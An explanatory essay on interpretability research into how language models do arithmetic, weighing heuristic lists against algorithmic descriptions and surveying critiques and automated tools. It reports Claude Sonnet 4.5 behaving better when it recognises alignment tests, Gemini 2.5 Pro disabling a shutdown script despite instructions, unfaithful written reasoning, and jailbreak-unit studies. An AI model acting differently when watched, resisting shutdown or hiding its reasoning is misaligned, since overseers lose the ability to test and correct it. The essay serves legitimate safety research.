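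Behaviour of this kind shows that a system doesn't need built-in symbols, but the system may still have developed something like them. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this, and note that attention resembles the way a conventional computer looks up an address in memory. They think the truth probably lies between the view that networks implement symbolic systems and the view that networks make symbols unnecessary, and they call for studies of the networks' internal workings to find out.

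The total that Llama-3.1-8B computes for questions about months is an intermediate case. The model can often use the total from an ordinary sum instead, much as a symbolic program uses a variable. Yet the model seems to build the total from positions on several circles. For this task, a symbolic description fits the order of the steps, while the addition step can be described in terms of circles.

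## What can be read off a model whose method is many rules

If a model uses a two-step method, as Llama-3.1-8B does for questions about months, researchers can check which step failed when an answer is wrong. A list of thousands of rules for subtraction is harder to use, but how much that matters depends on whether people want to predict the model's answers to new problems, explain its errors, change its behaviour precisely, or show that it never behaves in a certain way.

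Many researchers expect to find something better than a list of rules. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes their working assumption that the circuits in a trained network implement algorithms that people can describe, at least to some degree. It also calls their field "largely a qualitative science" that still relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles.

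### Four uses of a known method

Anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can run it to find out how it answers 226 − 68, so a description helps with prediction only if it is quicker than running the model or covers problems that nobody has tried. A list of rules saves little time, because someone has to work out how strongly each rule applies and add up their effects, which repeats much of the model's own work. Raw numbers help even less. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out, researchers can record every weight and activation in a model and still be unable to predict its response to a new prompt. A labelled list could at least show that no range rule covers a result of 4,158. If a model reliably followed the column method, a few lines describing that method would predict its answers to sums of any length.

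The list of rules is more useful for explaining errors. If a model answers 168 instead of 158, researchers can see which rules contributed most to 168. But each error needs its own explanation, whereas a teacher who knows that a child forgets to borrow can explain a whole class of errors and predict which subtraction problems the child will get wrong.

Overlapping rules make a model difficult to change precisely. Removing all the neurons that matched one rule in Llama 3 only partly disrupted the relevant sums, and those neurons also help with other sums. By contrast, changing one step of a procedure has a predictable effect on every problem that uses the step.

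However, some changes to a model's behaviour don't require knowing its method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic. In alignment tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers raised the rate to about 8% without needing to know how the model recognises a test. They used a technique called steering, subtracting a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations.

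Showing that a behaviour is absent is the most demanding use of this kind of analysis. Suppose a model had a special rule that affected only 226 − 68. There are 45,451 subtractions with numbers up to 300 and no negative answer. If researchers ranked neurons by their effect on 100 of these, chosen at random, there would be about a 0.2% chance that 226 − 68 was among them, so the neuron behind the special rule would almost certainly be missing from their list. Researchers could run all 45,451 subtractions, but nobody can run every possible conversation.

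A short procedure would make a proof possible. For example, we can prove that the column method never treats 226 − 68 as a special case. But to apply this proof to a model, researchers would also have to show that nothing else in the model affects the answer.

### Heuristics as the unit of explanation

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that researchers should accept a list of heuristics as an explanation of a model. It argues that the basic unit of interpretability should be the heuristic rather than the feature, because a heuristic describes what part of a network does and not only what it represents. It defines a heuristic broadly, as any simple, local function that people can interpret, including a logical operation, a piece of arithmetic or a lookup. Heuristics in one layer can use the results of those in earlier layers, so a "bag" of heuristics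 can contain a search or a plan.

The post describes three degrees of success:

- In a weak victory, researchers can break down any single pass through a model into heuristics and reproduce its output from them. The post guesses that this would take between a thousand and a million heuristics per pass.
- In a medium victory, they know all the heuristics that a model uses for one task.
- In a strong victory, they know every heuristic in the model and how they all combine.

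A weak victory would explain individual errors but, as the post acknowledges, might reveal nothing about how the model would respond to a different input. Predicting that response requires at least a medium victory, and showing that a behaviour is absent generally requires a strong one. Even a weak victory could take a lot of work. If a person spent ten seconds reading each heuristic behind a single token, a thousand heuristics would take almost three hours and a million would take 116 days.

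The most serious objection the post raises to its own proposal is that a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any computation, so the hypothesis seems impossible to refute. The post replies that it is really claiming people will be able to understand the pieces, which could turn out to be false. This is a fair reply, but the hypothesis then depends on whether understandable pieces are enough to rebuild the computation. Nobody has yet shown that they are for Llama 3's arithmetic.

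Another objection is that simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures, so researchers will collect more evidence for them whether or not they are more common. The post also concedes that its proposal may add little, because the best way to find heuristics might be to keep looking for features. It accepts that one forward pass can have several good explanations, so the proposal isn't undermined if addition can be explained by either rules or circles. But it requires an explanation to capture all of the computation, and the existing lists of heuristics for arithmetic don't.

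### Starting from a candidate algorithm

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have collected too many isolated mechanisms without clear hypotheses, and should instead propose candidate algorithms and test whether models use them. They also want a library of basic operations that models combine in different tasks. If a model used a known algorithm, researchers could use what mathematicians have already proved about it.

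In their case study, Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters received a description of connected rooms and had to determine whether a path led from the lobby to a goal. There are two textbook ways to search such a map. Breadth-first search checks every room one door away, then every room two doors away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one route to its end before going back to try another.

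The researchers treated each layer as a possible step and assumed that the two rooms with the most similar representations were the ones the model was processing. They compared the resulting sequence with every possible run of the two algorithms. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search in the right order, and 24% matched depth-first search. The larger model didn't match either algorithm closely.

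In the smaller model, attention from the last token favoured rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers and rooms on the wrong path in three. Eberle and colleagues suggest that the model gradually directs attention towards the goal instead of searching exhaustively.

This shows that a definite hypothesis is useful because it can fail, but also that the failure can be hard to interpret. The comparison would miss a search if the model carried out several steps in one layer, or represented the current room in some way other than similarity. The study also observed attention and representations without altering them, so it doesn't establish that the favoured rooms cause the answer. The result is evidence against a particular layer-by-layer version of two algorithms, and leaves many others open.

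### Doubts that short descriptions exist

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that trained networks generally have compact descriptions. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows how many rules a perfect Go player would need, and any small set of them would leave out rules that matter a great deal.

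Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with human-like abilities to resemble Go, because much of what people know consists of particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a network has to store them. The code that trains a network, by contrast, may be under a hundred lines long. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks learn, and think neuroscientists should do the same with brains.

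Their argument explains why a model's knowledge of balloons should have no short description, but subtraction is simple, more like tic-tac-toe. If Llama 3 has a long method for subtraction, the complexity of the world can't be the whole reason. Studying training could test whether the method is long because training put little pressure on the model to find a shorter one. It could also show how to produce models with simpler methods, but it wouldn't explain why a finished model gets a particular sum wrong.

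Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott write in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary also tends to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

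The argument from size is convincing for a whole model but not for each of its abilities. A terabyte of weights could contain a compact circuit for subtraction alongside many facts. The point about unusual cases is stronger, since a summary such as "the smaller Llama 3 subtracts" leaves out the problems that the model gets wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. In one of their examples, researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled a specific task, and those parts worked less well when the format changed slightly. They recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one such intervention.

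They describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent", which is too strong. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists improvements that came out of such work. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These examples show that understanding a mechanism can help engineers design models, but not that anyone can verify what a finished model will or won't do.

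### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had earlier worked out how a small network adds, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead.

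The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should indicate progress on the problem. It recommends trying prompts, steering, probes and the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "method minimalism".

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 on these tools, often judging them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but it was unclear what a given amount of error meant for practical purposes. The team learned more from trying practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few learned features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers the tools useful for discovering things nobody thought to look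 for.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal. It compares simpler methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding why a safety method works should also make it easier to tell whether it will work on future models.

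As evidence of progress, the reply compares two circuits for behaviours of similar complexity. A circuit from 2022 had more than 1,500 channels (over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each) and left out the MLPs. A recent one needs about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the recent circuit comes from a model that OpenAI trained from scratch to have few connections, so it shows that researchers can build models with shorter methods, not that existing models have them. The reply acknowledges this difference and predicts that the approach could extend to existing models.

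A commenter on the reply doubts that a person could fully understand a model, even with unlimited time for each question. To be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model could make it wrong. Redundant components that take over from damaged ones make this harder. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether there could be a good explanation for each small region of a model's inputs but none for all of them together. A bag of heuristics could be like this. Researchers could still predict answers within a region if they knew where each explanation stopped applying.

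*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique of the pragmatic approach, argues that when researchers judge work by whether it beats simpler methods on a task, they keep whatever improves the score, even if it doesn't improve their understanding. DeepMind's team recognises a version of this problem. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a test but fail to detect strategic deception.

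The two sides therefore disagree more about which use matters most than about arithmetic. Steering and similar methods can already change some behaviours without a full account of the model. Supporting a claim that a behaviour is absent would require a much more complete account, and it is uncertain whether anyone can produce one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six approaches with different goals. They are unsure whether current methods are enough to address the failures that behavioural tests miss.

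### Automated labels

A list of thousands of rules would be more useful if computers could write, check and search it. The classifier that Nikankin and colleagues built, and that Naganna and colleagues reused, can't discover a new type of rule, because people chose the types in advance.

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) removes that restriction with a system called MechaRule. A language model compares problems the studied model gets right with ones it gets wrong, and proposes conditions such as "first operand divisible by 3". MechaRule then looks for units whose removal changes whether answers are correct, and learns a rule that predicts when each removal will have this effect.

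To save time, MechaRule removes units in groups and searches within a group only if it might contain an important unit. If just one of 1,024 units mattered, repeatedly halving the group could find it with ten removals. In comparisons with exhaustive searches, MechaRule found 97% of the units with the largest effects using about 2% of the computation. It can miss a unit whose effect disappears when the rest of its group is removed too.

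Sovrano and colleagues tested three models with up to seven billion parameters on arithmetic and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They found 1,749 influential units across the two tasks. For 399 of them (23%), the rule scored at least 0.70 on new cases, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

This is much lower than the 91% of neurons that matched a rule in Llama 3, but the test is harder because a rule had to predict what would happen when the unit was removed, not just describe when it was active. The units were also coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not neurons, so some of the missing rules might be easier to find for individual neurons.

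Removing the units that MechaRule found disrupted at least 97.6% of the eligible correct answers and successful jailbreaks. It also corrected up to 72.8% of the eligible arithmetic errors. The corrections suggest that some units push towards wrong answers, but removing them isn't a useful repair, because the same units support correct answers.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling of whole circuits. The paper tests its system on how Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas. The system groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and promote the same answers, and a language model describes each group. A second model then predicts the group's behaviour from the description alone. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual values for eight groups.

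| What the label describes | Human labels | Automated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the prompt that activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Answers that the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The automated labels did as well as the human ones on inputs and better on outputs, but they had an advantage because the system generates several candidate labels and keeps the highest-scoring one. Results also varied between groups. For the inputs to the group that promotes "Austin", the automated label scored 0.437 and the human label 0.665.

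Other systems let a language model plan the experiments too. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) receives 20 prompts and a list of a circuit's components, then proposes and tests a role for each component. If the model uses a bag of heuristics, 20 prompts may include few examples of any one heuristic. A rule for results between 150 and 180 would apply to only about two of 20 random subtractions, so the agent would have to come up with more examples itself. Eberle and colleagues doubt that current models can design rigorous tests of this kind without people.

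Automated labels make long lists more practical for explaining errors and for choosing which parts to alter. Prediction requires better labels, accurate enough to replace the neurons. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests testing this by replacing a model's activations with values predicted from the explanations and checking whether the model still performs well. Passing this test wouldn't establish that the model lacks a particular behaviour. If 1% of 3,200 labels were wrong, the votes might hardly change, but any of the 32 mislabelled neurons could matter in a rare case.

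### Written working as a place to find a method

A model can follow the column method by writing out the steps, even if it can't do so in a single pass. Each pass then has to produce only a small result, which a bag of heuristics might do very reliably, and the text stores that result for later passes.

Eberle and colleagues note that written steps can be easier to analyse as an algorithm than the activations within a pass. They also suggest that a model might move a process such as search into its text, leaving each pass to do something simpler. Written steps would help with the first two uses in particular. If a model got each column right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, we could predict that it would get about 99% of ten-column sums and 90% of hundred-column sums right. We could also find the column where it made a mistake.

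All this depends on whether the model uses what it writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying a 1 didn't match its internal computation, but it gave the description after answering. Working written before an answer can influence the answer, since later passes take the earlier text as input, but it may not. Eberle and colleagues cite studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Stechly and colleagues as evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful to a model's real reasoning or unrelated to it.

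For subtraction, researchers could test this by changing a step in the model's working. If they changed the result for the units column of 226 − 68 from 8 to 7, a model that relied on its working should answer 157. If it still answered 158, it must have obtained the last digit in some other way, perhaps by detecting the mistake and recalculating.

Google DeepMind's team also used written reasoning as a source of hypotheses to test. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it finished them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

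The new prompt is better evidence than the written reasoning alone, because the explanation predicted its effect. It isn't conclusive, since a model with a mild tendency to resist shutdown might also comply with a firmer instruction. The written reasoning couldn't have ruled out such a tendency either. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* worries that a future system could encrypt its thoughts, leaving nothing for people to read. That is speculation, but a model's text is incomplete even if the model hides nothing, because the text doesn't show how each forward pass works.

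### How far the cases reach

The detailed studies of arithmetic cover open models with up to 70 billion parameters and one commercial model from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the tasks have short prompts and single-token answers. The automated systems have similar limits. MechaRule's largest model has seven billion parameters, and Arora and colleagues extended some of their analyses to their largest, which has 32 billion.

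Nobody appears to have published a comparable account of how a frontier model from 2026 does arithmetic. One obstacle is the resources required. Google DeepMind's team began its shutdown study with written reasoning partly because more elaborate methods of examining the model's internals were hard to apply at the scale of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of its time, and found a direction that affects its behaviour, but they did not identify the steps of a method.

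Comparisons within a model family give a little evidence about the effect of size. The larger Llama 3 depended on its heuristic neurons about as much as the smaller one did, and the larger Llama 3.1 was no closer to a textbook search algorithm. So there is no sign that models switch to a recognisable procedure between 8 and 70 billion parameters. But the models in each comparison are closely related and had similar training, while newer models may differ in training as much as in size. A model trained to reason at length in writing might have less need for an elaborate method within a single pass, or it might learn a better one from the worked examples it produces.
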